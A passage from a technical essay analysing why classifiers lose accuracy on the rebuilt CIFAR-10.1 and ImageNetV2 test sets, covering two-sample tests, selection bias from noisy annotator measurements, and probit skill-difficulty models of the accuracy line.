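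Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between original images, 0.48 between new ones and 0.47 across the sets. Then MMD² is 0.50 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be equal apart from sampling error, so MMD² would be about zero. For many kernels, including the Gaussian, the population MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A permutation test shows whether the measured value is larger than expected by chance.

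A test with a pixel-based kernel will detect any difference given enough images, but it may need an enormous number, because two photographs of the same cat can have very different pixel values if the cat has moved. *Learning Deep Kernels* therefore trains a neural network to turn each image into a short list of features, and multiplies the similarity of the features by a Gaussian similarity of the pixels. A small constant added to the feature similarity ensures that the pixels still count when the features are not similar at all, so the test can still detect any difference given enough data.

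Training maximises the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation, because that ratio largely determines the power of the test. Maximising MMD² alone would not work as well, because multiplying every similarity score by ten makes both MMD² and its standard deviation ten times as large without improving the test. Training and testing use separate images, because a network can always find some accidental difference between the images it was trained on.

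The discriminator experiment is a special case of this method. If the similarity of two images is defined as ¼ when the discriminator guesses "original" for both and 0 otherwise, the MMD equals the absolute difference between the discriminator's accuracy and one half. An accuracy of 53.1% therefore corresponds to an MMD of 0.031. This kernel discards a lot of information because it doesn't take into account how confident the network is in each guess.

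### Stronger tests

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* compared six tests on CIFAR-10 and version v4 of CIFAR-10.1. Each test learned from 1,000 images per set and then used the remaining thousand or so new images with an equal number of original ones. The threshold was 5%, and the results are averages over ten repetitions:

| Test | What it compares | Rejection rate, % |
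|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | Average similarity of learned features and pixels | 74.4 |
| Mean embedding | Average similarity to five chosen reference points | 58.8 |
| Discriminator scores | The discriminator's average confidence on each set | 52.9 |
| Discriminator accuracy | The share of correct guesses | 45.2 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | Average similarity of pixels, with a tuned width | 31.6 |
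| Smooth characteristic functions | The sets' profiles at five chosen frequencies | 17.1 |

If the distributions were the same, each test should reject about 5% of the time. Even the weakest test rejected more than three times as often. The CIFAR-10.1 team used the same kind of test as the one based on discriminator accuracy, which missed the difference more than half the time even with over twice as many test images as the team had. The team's failure to find a difference in 2019 is therefore unsurprising.

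The false-alarm checks in this study used data other than CIFAR-10. The test with the learned kernel rejected 5.7% of the time on average when both samples were real MNIST digits, and 5.1% of the time for particle-physics data. Santoro and Panaretos (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, also ran a false-alarm check on CIFAR-10 by comparing it with itself.

Santoro and Panaretos's test extends the MMD. A kernel implicitly places each image at a point in a very high-dimensional space, and the MMD is the distance between the centres of the two clouds of points. Their test also compares the clouds' spread in every direction. It treats each cloud as a bell-shaped distribution and measures the relative entropy between the two, which is the average evidence per observation for telling them apart. In theory, the relative entropy is zero if the original distributions are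 the same and infinite if they differ at all. With a finite number of images, a small added constant keeps it finite.

They drew 75 pairs of samples at each of four sizes and used 200 shuffles per test. They tried several kernel widths and added constants, and made the threshold stricter to allow for the number of attempts. The table gives rejection rates in percent for their likelihood-ratio test, a version that ignores the centres, and two refined MMD tests:

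| Images from each set | Likelihood ratio | Spread only | MMD adjusted for spread | MMD over several widths | All four, CIFAR-10 against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21 | 12 | 17 | 7 | 3–6 |
| 500 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 11 | 6–7 |
| 750 | 61 | 58 | 51 | 18 | 3–4 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 76 | 78 | 29 | 1–6 |

The rates in the control runs stay near 5% at every sample size, while the rates for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1 climb steadily as the samples grow. A small but real difference between the two test sets would produce this pattern. If a flaw in the statistical tests were causing false alarms, they should also appear in the control runs, where both samples come from CIFAR-10.

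The 75 repetitions are not independent, however, because they all draw their new images from the same set of about 2,000. Two samples of 1,000 share about half their new images. The rates measure how easily a test can detect the difference between CIFAR-10 and this set, but they cannot show how often another team's reproduction would differ from CIFAR-10.

Santoro and Panaretos told the test sets apart with 1,000 images, using standard kernels rather than a trained network. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* notes that Gaussian kernels on pixels can detect pixel-level changes in simple images, but would need huge samples to detect changes of subject in natural photographs. Part of the difference between the test sets may therefore be visible in fairly crude properties, such as colour, contrast or framing.

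*Learning Deep Kernels* also looked for the single existing image whose similarity to the two sets differed most. A test based on that one image rejected the hypothesis that the sets come from the same distribution 65.3% of the time. Judging from the images chosen in ten runs, the difference might involve pictures with smaller objects than is typical for CIFAR-10. Small objects would plausibly be harder to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels, but the size difference is an impression from ten pictures, and the study did not measure object sizes.

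### Using more of the original images

CIFAR-10 has about 30 times as many images as CIFAR-10.1, yet the tests so far used equal numbers from each and ignored the rest. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes* works out how to choose a kernel when the numbers differ. In its experiment, each kernel learned from 1,000 new images and from 1,000 to 8,000 original ones, taken from all 60,000. One procedure used the extra original images only for training, and the other also used them in the test itself:

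| Original images per new image | Extra images in training only, % rejected | Extra images in training and test, % rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 67 |
| 2 | 72 | 88 |
| 4 | 75 | 98 |
| 8 | 82 | 99.9 |

The procedures differ little in the first row, given that each figure has a standard error of seven or eight points. In the last row, the second procedure almost always detects a difference between the test sets. Extra original images help by making the estimates of average similarity within the original set and across the two sets more precise. The benefit is limited because the new set stays the same size. When the distributions are the same, using unlimited original images instead of equal numbers from each set would at most halve the standard deviation of the estimated MMD². The permutation method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so poor calibration cannot explain a rejection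 rate of 99.9%.

AutoSciDACT, a 2025 system for finding unexpected patterns in scientific data, also separates the two sets. The difference exceeds ten standard deviations at most of the kernel widths tried. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the difference between the images, as it already was for the drop in accuracy. But the number of standard deviations grows with the amount of data and the sensitivity of the test, so it does not measure the size of the difference.

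### Detectable differences and harmful ones

An accuracy drop proves that the two distributions differ, but they can also differ without one. The total variation distance between them limits how much any classifier's accuracy can change, and the actual change can be zero. If every photograph in a copy of CIFAR-10 were made very slightly brighter, a two-sample test with enough images would almost certainly detect the difference, but most classifiers' accuracy would hardly change.

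CIFAR-10.1 has several known differences from the original test set that are harmless or nearly harmless. The left-out keywords create a total variation distance of up to 0.05, and the shortage of ships in v4 adds a little more, but correcting the class balance and considering more keywords barely changed the scores. The original test set also contains near-duplicates of training images, which the team kept out of the new one. Any of these differences could contribute to a rejection.

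They probably do not explain all the rejections. For example, with 1,000 images from each set, a test that only counted ships, and counted them perfectly, would reject about a third of the time, whereas the likelihood-ratio test rejected 82% of the time. But we cannot tell from rejection rates how much of the remaining difference involves harder pictures and how much involves, say, slightly different colours.

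A difference between the test sets can be hard to detect and still have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose someone replaced 9 of every 100 original images with pictures that VGG-15 always gets wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 93% to just under 85%, which matches the entire observed drop. An ordinary two-sample test would have to detect the replacements without any information about which images VGG-15 gets wrong.

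A test for a drop in accuracy can need far fewer images, especially if labels are available. VGG-15 makes about 7 mistakes per 100 original images and 15 per 100 new ones. A rule that raises an alarm at 12 or more mistakes in 100 labelled images would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time and catch the drop about 84% of the time. The best test in Santoro and Panaretos' comparison needed 1,000 images from each set for similar power. The labelled test does better because it uses only the classifier's mistakes, whereas a general test has to detect any difference among 3,072 pixel values. However, its result applies only to VGG-15, and it would miss any shift that leaves VGG-15's accuracy unchanged.

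Someone running a classifier on new images usually has no labels for them. D3M, a monitoring method published in 2025, tries to detect harmful shifts without labels by comparing the classifier with other models that fit the training data about as well. It raises an alarm if the models disagree more on the new images than on held-out images from the original distribution. The method uses disagreement because when two models give different labels to an image with one correct label, at least one of them must be wrong. A uniform change in brightness that doesn't affect any model's predictions would not raise an alarm, even if a two-sample test could easily detect it.

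CIFAR-10.1 is a natural test case for such methods because the shift is subtle but lowered the accuracy of every classifier the team tried. It is also a difficult test case. Mania and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and a method based on disagreement cannot detect an error that all the models share. If all the models misclassify many of the harder new images in the same way, disagreement will rise by less than accuracy falls.

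## Selection bias in rebuilding a dataset

The old and new images come from different distributions, although Recht and colleagues took several precautions against picking hard images. A rebuilt test set can be harder than the original even if its makers follow the original procedure and don't favor hard images. The best-studied example is ImageNetV2, which the same team also built for its 2019 study.

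### ImageNetV2 and its three versions

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidates from image search engines and photo sites such as Flickr. They showed each candidate to several workers on Mechanical Turk and kept those that a convincing majority said showed the class. Researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set.

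To rebuild this test set, Recht and colleagues collected candidate images from Flickr, using only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of a class, and clicked on every image that belonged to the class, even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who clicked on it is its selection frequency. The team also put at least three original validation images of the same class into each grid, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for old and new images.

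From this one pool of candidates, the team built three test sets of 10,000 images, ten per class:

| Test set | How the team picked the images | Average selection frequency, % | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original images of the class | 73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85 | −3.2 |
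| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequency | 93 | +2.1 |
| Original validation images | | 71 | |

MatchedFrequency is the closest copy of the original, and most people who write "ImageNetV2" mean this version. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 60% and 80%, the team took four of its ten new goldfish pictures from that range. The team reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain the 14-point spread in accuracy.

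That spread is larger than most classifiers' entire drop on CIFAR-10.1. The rule for picking images also affects the kind of images a class contains. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares ImageNet with LAIONet, a similar dataset whose makers picked web images by their captions rather than by eye. Images within a class resemble one another more in ImageNet than in LAIONet, and the versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies are closer to LAIONet. People who pick by eye seem to prefer typical examples, and a laxer rule lets in more variety.

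Two rows of the table are puzzling, however. Classifiers are almost 12 points less accurate on MatchedFrequency than on the original images, even though workers selected its images slightly more often on average. They are also 3 points less accurate on Threshold0.7, although workers selected its images 85% of the time and the original ones only 71% of the time. Either selection frequency is a poor measure of how hard an image is for a classifier, or the frequencies of the old and new images are not comparable.

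### Matching on noisy measurements

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the original and rebuilt datasets are not comparable. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of how often workers would click on an image. If 70% of all possible workers would click on a certain image, the frequency measured with ten workers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, and at least nine of the ten will click on it about one time in seven. Underestimates are also common, so the measurements are right on average.

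The old and new images also come from different pools. The original images had already passed ImageNet's filter, but the Flickr candidates were raw search results, and many were unclear or irrelevant. Classifiers scored about 21 points lower on the Flickr pool than on the original images.

Suppose eight of ten workers clicked on a Flickr candidate, and eight of ten also clicked on an original image. The Flickr pool has many mediocre images that can reach eight clicks by luck and fewer excellent ones that can fall to eight by bad luck, so the candidate's true frequency is probably below 80%. Mediocre images are rarer among the originals, so the original image's true frequency is probably higher than the candidate's. If someone pairs thousands of images this way, the new ones will on average be less recognisable than the originals, even though their measured frequencies are equal.

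This is a case of regression to the mean. Items picked for their high measurements usually score lower when measured again, because luck helped some of them qualify. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, while those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that match pile A by landing heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do so. These coins' records look exactly like those of the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will land heads five times on average.

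Analyzing the first ten flips cannot reveal the mistake, because the kept coins all have perfect records. MatchedFrequency's average of 73% has the same problem, because it comes from the measurements the team used to pick the images. The 71% for the original images does not, since ImageNet's makers picked them years earlier using other workers' answers.

### The mixture formula

Engstrom and colleagues also calculate the size of the effect in a simple model, where the true frequencies in each pool follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The candidates' frequencies follow Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a+b), and the frequencies of the original images, the target, follow Beta(a+1, b). With a = b = 2, the mean frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the target.

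Each candidate gets a measured frequency from n workers. The person rebuilding the dataset then accepts it with a probability proportional to:

share of target images with this measured frequency / share of candidates with this measured frequency

With perfect measurements, this rule would reproduce the target exactly. With n workers, the ratio for an image that k of them clicked on is proportional to (k + a)/(n + a + b). An image with true frequency s gets n × s clicks on average, so its average chance of acceptance is proportional to:

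(n × s + a) / (n + a + b)

The n × s part favours recognisable images in just the right proportion and produces the target distribution. The a part is the same for every image, however bad, and so it lets in an unfiltered sample of the pool. Adding the two parts gives the distribution of true frequencies in the new dataset:

n/(n+a+b) × Beta(a+1, b) + (a+b)/(n+a+b) × Beta(a, b)

For a = b = 2 and n = 10, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The new dataset behaves as though 71% of it came from the target and 29% came straight from the candidate pool. Its mean true frequency is:

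(10/14) × 0.6 + (4/14) × 0.5 ≈ 0.571

The intended mean was 0.6, and the accepted images' measured frequencies do average 0.6, so the match looks perfect on paper. More workers reduce the error but never remove it:

| Workers per image | Share that behaves like the raw pool, % | Mean true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 9 | 0.591 |

A larger number of images would not help at all. With a million images and ten workers each, the mean would still be 0.571.

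The beta curves here only illustrate how unbiased measurements can produce a biased dataset. The size of the effect on ImageNetV2 depends on the true frequencies of the real images.

### Measuring the frequencies again

Engstrom and colleagues took new measurements by collecting answers from 40 workers for every image in MatchedFrequency and for a subset of the original validation images. Each grid mixed ten original images, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr candidates and six images of other classes as a check on the workers. Workers could not tell which dataset an image came from.

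In the second measurement, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, each with a margin of 0.1 points. The new images had gone from two points ahead in the first measurement to 4.5 points behind, as regression to the mean predicts.

Both averages are also much higher than the first time. Engstrom and colleagues paid more, admitted only workers with a good record and shuffled the images for each worker, and they think these changes improved the quality of the answers. The changes should affect old and new images alike, but the 4.5-point difference may partly reflect the new setup.

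To answer this, they also went back to the first team's data and ran three checks:

- **Fewer workers.** They repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as it should if noise in the measurements is making the new set harder.
- **Held-out workers.** They matched images using five workers' answers and measured the result with the remaining workers. The answers used for matching overstated the true average frequency by two to three points.
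- **A better pool.** They first removed the candidates that fewer than two of four held-out workers had clicked on, then matched as before with the other workers' answers. The resulting dataset had almost the same measured frequency as one from the full pool, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on it.

The last check is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because the quality of the pool would have made no difference if the matching had worked.

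To convert the difference in frequency into points of accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how classifiers would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the original ones. In principle, this is an average of a classifier's accuracy on the new images at each level of frequency, weighted by that level's share of the original images. But even 40 workers give noisy frequencies, so the simple calculation repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. They therefore made two further estimates. One uses the jackknife, a standard method that leaves out one worker at a time, measures how the result changes and extrapolates to an unlimited number of workers. The other models the unseen true frequencies with smooth curves.

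| Method | Remaining accuracy drop, points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Weighting by the 40 workers' answers | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, the failed matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. More than half of that reduction comes from the simple weighting, which needs no assumption about the shape of the curves, so the result does not depend mainly on the most elaborate model. The exact figure is less certain. The first team's data cannot confirm it, because ten workers per image are too few for these methods. The held-out workers in those data also found a difference of only one or two points between old and new images. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a small difference in the averages can go with a large correction. If half the workers clicked on nothing, the difference would halve but its effect on accuracy would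 stay the same.

The correction also lowers the slope of the fitted line for ImageNet from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so better classifiers no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old ones. The slope is therefore weaker evidence against overfitting on ImageNet. The slope for CIFAR-10.1 is much steeper, at 1.69, but the ImageNet result shows that having more hard images in a new test set can raise a slope above one.

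### What explains the remaining points

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that their correction may be too small. It treats all workers as interchangeable, but some click on more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that their model leaves out. Standards may also have changed between the two experiments. The original images met the first workers' standards and then did well with the later workers, while the new images had to satisfy only the later workers. Both effects are hard to measure now. The remaining 3.6 points could also include overfitting or a difference in the images that selection frequency does not capture.

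Selection frequency is an incomplete measure of difficulty. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that a standard network is usually more accurate on classes with high selection frequencies, but that some classes clearly don't follow this trend. This could happen with a photograph labeled "desk" that also shows a keyboard and a mug. Nearly every worker would agree that it contains a desk, but a classifier that answers "keyboard" would be marked wrong.

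Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that images with more than one valid label cause most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. They tested 315 classifiers, which lost 6 to 14 points by the usual measure. When any valid label counted as correct, the losses ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point. A third measure, based on how many of an image's valid labels a classifier ranks near the top, gave losses of 0 to 6 points. According to the labels they used, 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet images.

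That comparison is weaker than it looks, because two different teams produced the labels. For the original images, annotators chose from eight suggested labels. For ImageNetV2, they chose from 20, and more experienced annotators then reviewed the doubtful cases, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). People who see more suggestions will probably accept more labels. The same paper cites a fairer comparison by Vaishaal Shankar, who helped make both replications, and colleagues. They examined 1,000 images from each set and found several valid labels for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones. With samples of that size, the difference is only about two standard errors.

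More generous labels for the new images would raise accuracy on them and shrink the drop even if the two sets contained the same mix of pictures. The third measure also gives equal weight to every group of images with the same number of labels, so the 161 original images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. Its loss of 0 to 6 points is therefore not the loss on a typical image. Even so, most classifiers did somewhat worse on new images than on old ones with the same number of labels.

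Images with several objects may well explain part of the 3.6 points, but their share cannot simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to failed matching, because an image with several objects can also have a low selection frequency. The evidence for failed matching is better because the same workers judged old and new images in the same grids. Multiple labels should matter much less on CIFAR-10, because the original instructions allowed only one prominent object per image and few images could fit two of its classes, such as frog and truck.

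### What carries over to CIFAR-10.1

Nobody measured selection frequencies for CIFAR-10.1, so the correction used for ImageNetV2 cannot be computed for it. The fact that about 70% of the ImageNetV2 drop disappeared after correction is no reason to expect the same for CIFAR-10.1.

The selection-bias explanation for ImageNetV2 does not automatically apply to CIFAR-10.1. ImageNetV2 was built by trying to match raw candidates to images that had already passed a filter, while CIFAR-10.1 was built mostly by repeating the original filter. If two teams apply equally strict and equally noisy filters to the same pool, they make the same kinds of mistakes, and neither dataset should be harder on average. Selection bias could therefore make CIFAR-10.1 harder only if the standards or the pool changed.

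Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that selection standards differed. The ImageNet experiment shows that changing the standards can have a large effect, but not that they changed here or in which direction. Authors A and B may have accepted harder pictures than the students, perhaps because they had spent more time looking at tiny photographs. But Author B's review and the accepted images that Author A looked at first should have kept the standard close to the original.

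*Accuracy on the Line* describes CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 as distribution shifts arising from changes in the annotators' filtering. This is a fair description of how the datasets were made, since both drew on Tiny Images, but the study did not measure the annotators' standards.

### A pool that had already been picked over

The other possibility is that the pool had changed, because Author A chose from images that were not already in CIFAR-10. This could make a test set harder even if the selection standards stayed the same.

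Suppose a keyword has 1,000 correctly labelled images, of which 600 are clear and 400 are hard. Anyone who follows the instructions accepts a clear image 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The students accept 360 clear images and 40 hard ones, so 10% of their picks are hard. If all 400 go into CIFAR-10, 240 clear images and 360 hard ones remain. Author A, applying the same standards, accepts 144 of the clear images and 36 of the hard ones, so 20% of Author A's picks are hard. A classifier that correctly labels 96% of clear images and 56% of hard ones would score 92% on the students' picks and 88% on Author A's.

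The result depends heavily on how many of the accepted images CIFAR-10 used. Suppose the students accepted the same 400 images but the researchers used only a random 100 of them. Then 510 clear images and 390 hard ones remain, 11% of Author A's picks are hard, and the classifier scores 91.5%, a drop of half a point instead of 4 points.

The bias also depends on how consistently people judge images. The example assumes that Author A might accept an image that the students had rejected. If everyone always made the same decision about the same image, Author A could accept only images that the students had accepted and the researchers had not used, and these would be no harder than the rest. As with ImageNetV2, the bias comes from noisy judgements together with a poorer pool.

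Several facts suggest the real effect was small. CIFAR-10 had not used up the images for any keyword, Recht and colleagues had to search only one of the 250 keywords in full, and they found more than four candidates for every place in their deliberately small test set.

Enough acceptable images remained, but these facts don't show that they were as easy as those already taken. As with the alley cats, a keyword can have few suitable images left even when many images remain, and CIFAR-10 had taken far more from some other keywords. "Tabby cat" accounts for 1.78% of CIFAR-10, or nearly 1,070 images. Krizhevsky's account gives about 3,000 images for a single search term, so CIFAR-10 had taken more than a third of all results for that keyword, counting both correct and incorrect ones. If only 44% of the results were correct, as Torralba and colleagues found in their sample for images beyond the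 hundredth result, CIFAR-10 had taken about four fifths of the usable ones. That share is a rough guess, since searches for tabby cats may well have been more accurate than average.

The other rebuilt datasets are consistent with a depleted pool. Different people picked the ciFAIR replacements and CIFAR-10.2 from the same leftover images, and classifiers were less accurate on both than on the original images. Differences in personal standards should sometimes produce an easier set, whereas a poorer pool would make every set harder. But there are only three such sets, and the later annotators could all have been more lenient than the students. The mislabelled images that *Deephys* found in CIFAR-10.2 point to lenient or careless annotation in at least that case.

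Chance, countable defects and reuse of the test set leave most of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1 unexplained for most classifiers, so selection is the obvious remaining candidate. But this is an argument by elimination. Nobody has shown directly that Author A and Author B were more lenient or that their pool was worse, so both explanations are still conjecture.

Two experiments could still provide direct evidence without access to Tiny Images. Researchers could mix the 2,021 new images with original ones and ask 40 people whether each image shows its class, as Engstrom and colleagues did for ImageNet. If people said yes less often for the new images, that would be a sign of selection bias, but it would not show whether more lenient annotators or a depleted pool had caused it. To distinguish these causes, researchers could compare the accuracy drop on keywords that CIFAR-10 had used heavily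 with the drop on keywords it had barely used. A depleted pool should mainly lower accuracy on the heavily used keywords, while more lenient annotators would probably have lowered it on both.

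## Why old and new accuracies fall on a line

Selection bias could have made the new images harder, but harder images alone would not explain why the accuracies of 34 very different classifiers fall close to one line. A good model of the drop has to reproduce several patterns. Every classifier loses accuracy, and classifiers with similar original accuracies lose similar amounts. As original accuracy rises, the drop shrinks from 15.4 points to 2.9, while the ratio of new errors to original errors grows from below 2 to around 3. The model should also predict no drop for random guessing, which is right 10% of the time on either test set.

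The CIFAR-10.1 team proposed one simple model in 2018 and another in 2019, both as illustrations of how a line could arise, not as the true explanation.

### Easy and hard images

In the 2018 model, Recht and colleagues divide all images into easy and hard ones. Easy images make up a share p₁ of the original test set and q₁ of the new one, and hard images make up the remaining shares, p₂ and q₂. A classifier mislabels a share e of the easy images and a share k × e of the hard ones. Better classifiers have a smaller e, but k is the same for all of them. This gives:

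original error = p₁e + p₂ke = e(p₁ + kp₂)

new error = q₁e + q₂ke = e(q₁ + kq₂)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels e:

new error / original error = (q₁ + kq₂) / (p₁ + kp₂) = R

R depends only on k and the two mixes of images, so it is the same for every classifier. Replacing each error with one minus accuracy turns this into a straight line:

new accuracy = R × original accuracy + (1 − R)

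The last step of the derivation in the 2018 paper leaves out the constant, 1 − R. This must be a mistake, because with a slope of 1.62 and no constant, an original accuracy of 93% would give a new accuracy of 151%.

If a classifier mislabels 4% of easy images and 44% of hard ones, k is 11. When the share of hard images rises from 10% to 25%, R is (0.75 + 2.75) / (0.9 + 1.1) = 1.75, and accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. A better classifier with half as many errors of each kind falls from 96% to 93%. Its drop is half as large, although k and the change in the images are the same. A slope well above one therefore needs no explanation beyond the larger share of hard images.

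The model fails on the error ratios, however. They should all equal R, but AlexNet's ratio is 1.7 and AutoAugment PyramidNet's is 2.8, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The model also implies that a perfect score on the original images means a perfect score on the new ones. Rewritten for errors, the 2019 fitted line is:

new error = 1.69 × original error + 3.7 points

A classifier with no original errors would still get 3.7% of the new images wrong. The model also cannot describe very weak classifiers, because with k at 11, a classifier that mislabels 10% of easy images would have to mislabel 110% of hard ones.

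One repair is to assume that errors on hard images shrink more slowly than errors on easy ones as classifiers improve. The error ratio then rises towards q₂/p₂, because nearly all the remaining errors are on hard images. To reach a ratio of 2.8, the new test set would need at least 2.8 times the original share of hard images. But this assumption doesn't specify exactly how the error rates on hard and easy images are related, so the model no longer predicts a line.

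### Skill and difficulty

In 2019, Recht and colleagues replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty t, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability F(s − t), where F(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. A classifier whose skill equals the image's difficulty is right half the time. If its skill is one unit higher than the difficulty, it is right 84% of the time, and if two units higher, 98%.

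The difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean m and variance v. The classifier's accuracy follows in three steps:

1. F(s − t) is the probability that a standard normal random number Z is no larger than s − t, which is the same as the probability that Z + t is no larger than s.
2. For an image picked at random, t is random too. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, so Z + t has mean m and variance v + 1.
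3. The probability that such a sum is no larger than s gives the accuracy:

accuracy = F((s − m) / √(v + 1))

The probit scale undoes F. A classifier's probit score on the original test set is therefore:

z = (s − m) / √(v + 1)

Let m′ and v′ be the mean and variance of difficulty in the new test set, and z′ the probit score there. Solving the equation above for s and substituting the result gives:

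z′ = z × √(v + 1) / √(v′ + 1) − (m′ − m) / √(v′ + 1)

The line's slope and offset don't depend on a classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope depends on how much difficulty varies within each set, and the offset depends mainly on how much harder the new images are on average. If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much in difficulty, the slope is exactly 1 and every classifier's probit score falls by the same amount.

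### Converting the scores

The table converts the published accuracies of six classifiers to the probit scale, with shifts calculated before rounding. The last column gives the drop each classifier would have had if its probit score had fallen by 0.46, the average of the six shifts.

| Classifier | Original probit score | New probit score | Shift | Actual drop, points | Drop from a shift of −0.46, points |
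|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 2.14 | 1.70 | −0.45 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 1.90 | 1.48 | −0.42 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 1.74 | 1.26 | −0.47 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| VGG-15 | 1.48 | 1.03 | −0.44 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| cuda-convnet | 1.20 | 0.76 | −0.44 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Weakest random features | 0.97 | 0.46 | −0.50 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

A single shift of −0.46 reproduces all six drops to within 1.5 points, as well as the error ratios that the mixture model could not match. It implies that errors grow by a factor of 1.8 for the weakest classifier and 2.9 for the best, and the actual factors are 1.9 and 2.8. The remaining differences between the classifiers' shifts are small enough to be sampling error, which has a 95% margin of about ±0.08 for VGG-15 and ±0.11 for AutoAugment PyramidNet.

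The shifts for all 34 classifiers are between −0.40 and −0.57, and a least-squares line through the converted scores has a slope of about 0.96 and an offset of about −0.41.

A probit slope near 1 is compatible with a slope of 1.7 in percentage points because a fixed probit shift lowers accuracy by fewer points near the top of the scale. A classifier with 98% accuracy has fewer images that it only just gets right than one with 83% accuracy, so a small increase in difficulty causes fewer new errors. If every classifier's probit accuracy shifted by −0.46, the weakest in the table would score 69.4% on the new images and the best 95.4%. The gap between them would be 26.0 points, compared with 15.1 on the original images, so the slope would be 1.72.

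The ImageNet results support this reading. The plain slope is only 1.11, and Recht and colleagues report that robustness rises less with accuracy than on CIFAR-10. After conversion to probits, their best ImageNet network shifts by −0.36, AlexNet by −0.31 and a much weaker older method by −0.32, so the probit slope is again close to 1. The plain slopes differ mostly because ImageNet classifiers score between 21% and 83%, where a fixed probit shift lowers accuracy by a fairly constant number of points. The probit shift is also smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though a typical ImageNet network lost 11 points and VGG-15 lost only 8 on CIFAR-10.

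### What is left of the slope

Recht et al. (2019) conclude from the slope that more accurate classifiers are more robust. That is true in percentage points, but on the probit scale all the classifiers lose about the same amount, as they would if every image were slightly harder. The probit scale seems better for comparing robustness because it allows for the ceiling at 100% and lets one number describe nearly all the results. On that scale, AutoAugment PyramidNet is more accurate than VGG-15 on both test sets but no more robust to the change between them.

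Much of the team's argument against adaptive overfitting also relied on the slope being greater than 1, meaning that classifiers improved more on the new images than on the old ones. But a uniformly harder test set would by itself produce a slope of about 1.7 in plain accuracy, so the observed slope should be compared with 1.7 rather than 1. On the probit scale, the baseline is 1, provided the two sets are equally varied in difficulty.

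By this stricter standard, there is still little sign that later classifiers overfitted more. At 98.4% accuracy, half a point of inflation would add about 0.11 to the size of the shift. The five AutoAugment networks, which are among the newest in the study, have an average shift of −0.49, compared with −0.47 for the four random-features classifiers, which use an older approach. For the AutoAugment networks, this difference corresponds to about a tenth of a point of accuracy, plus or minus roughly half a point.

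This estimate assumes that the old and new images vary equally in difficulty, which nobody has checked. If the new images vary less, the true slope is above 1, and overfitting could have pulled the measured slope back down. The true slope would have to be about 1.08 to hide half a point of overfitting in the AutoAugment networks, and about 1.4 to hide two points. A slope of 1.4 would require v + 1 to be nearly twice v′ + 1. The measured slope is therefore still evidence against severe overfitting that grew over time, but weaker evidence than it first appears. It also cannot be used to detect overfitting that lowered every classifier's probit score equally. The cross-validation results are unaffected because they do not use the slope.

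### Why different classifiers line up

The skill model assumes that a single number describes each classifier and that the same images are hard for all classifiers. It also does not identify the features that make a photograph hard, an objection that *Accuracy on the Line* makes to both models. In practice, an image counts as hard if classifiers get it wrong, so the good fit does not show whether small objects, odd poses or something else caused the drop.

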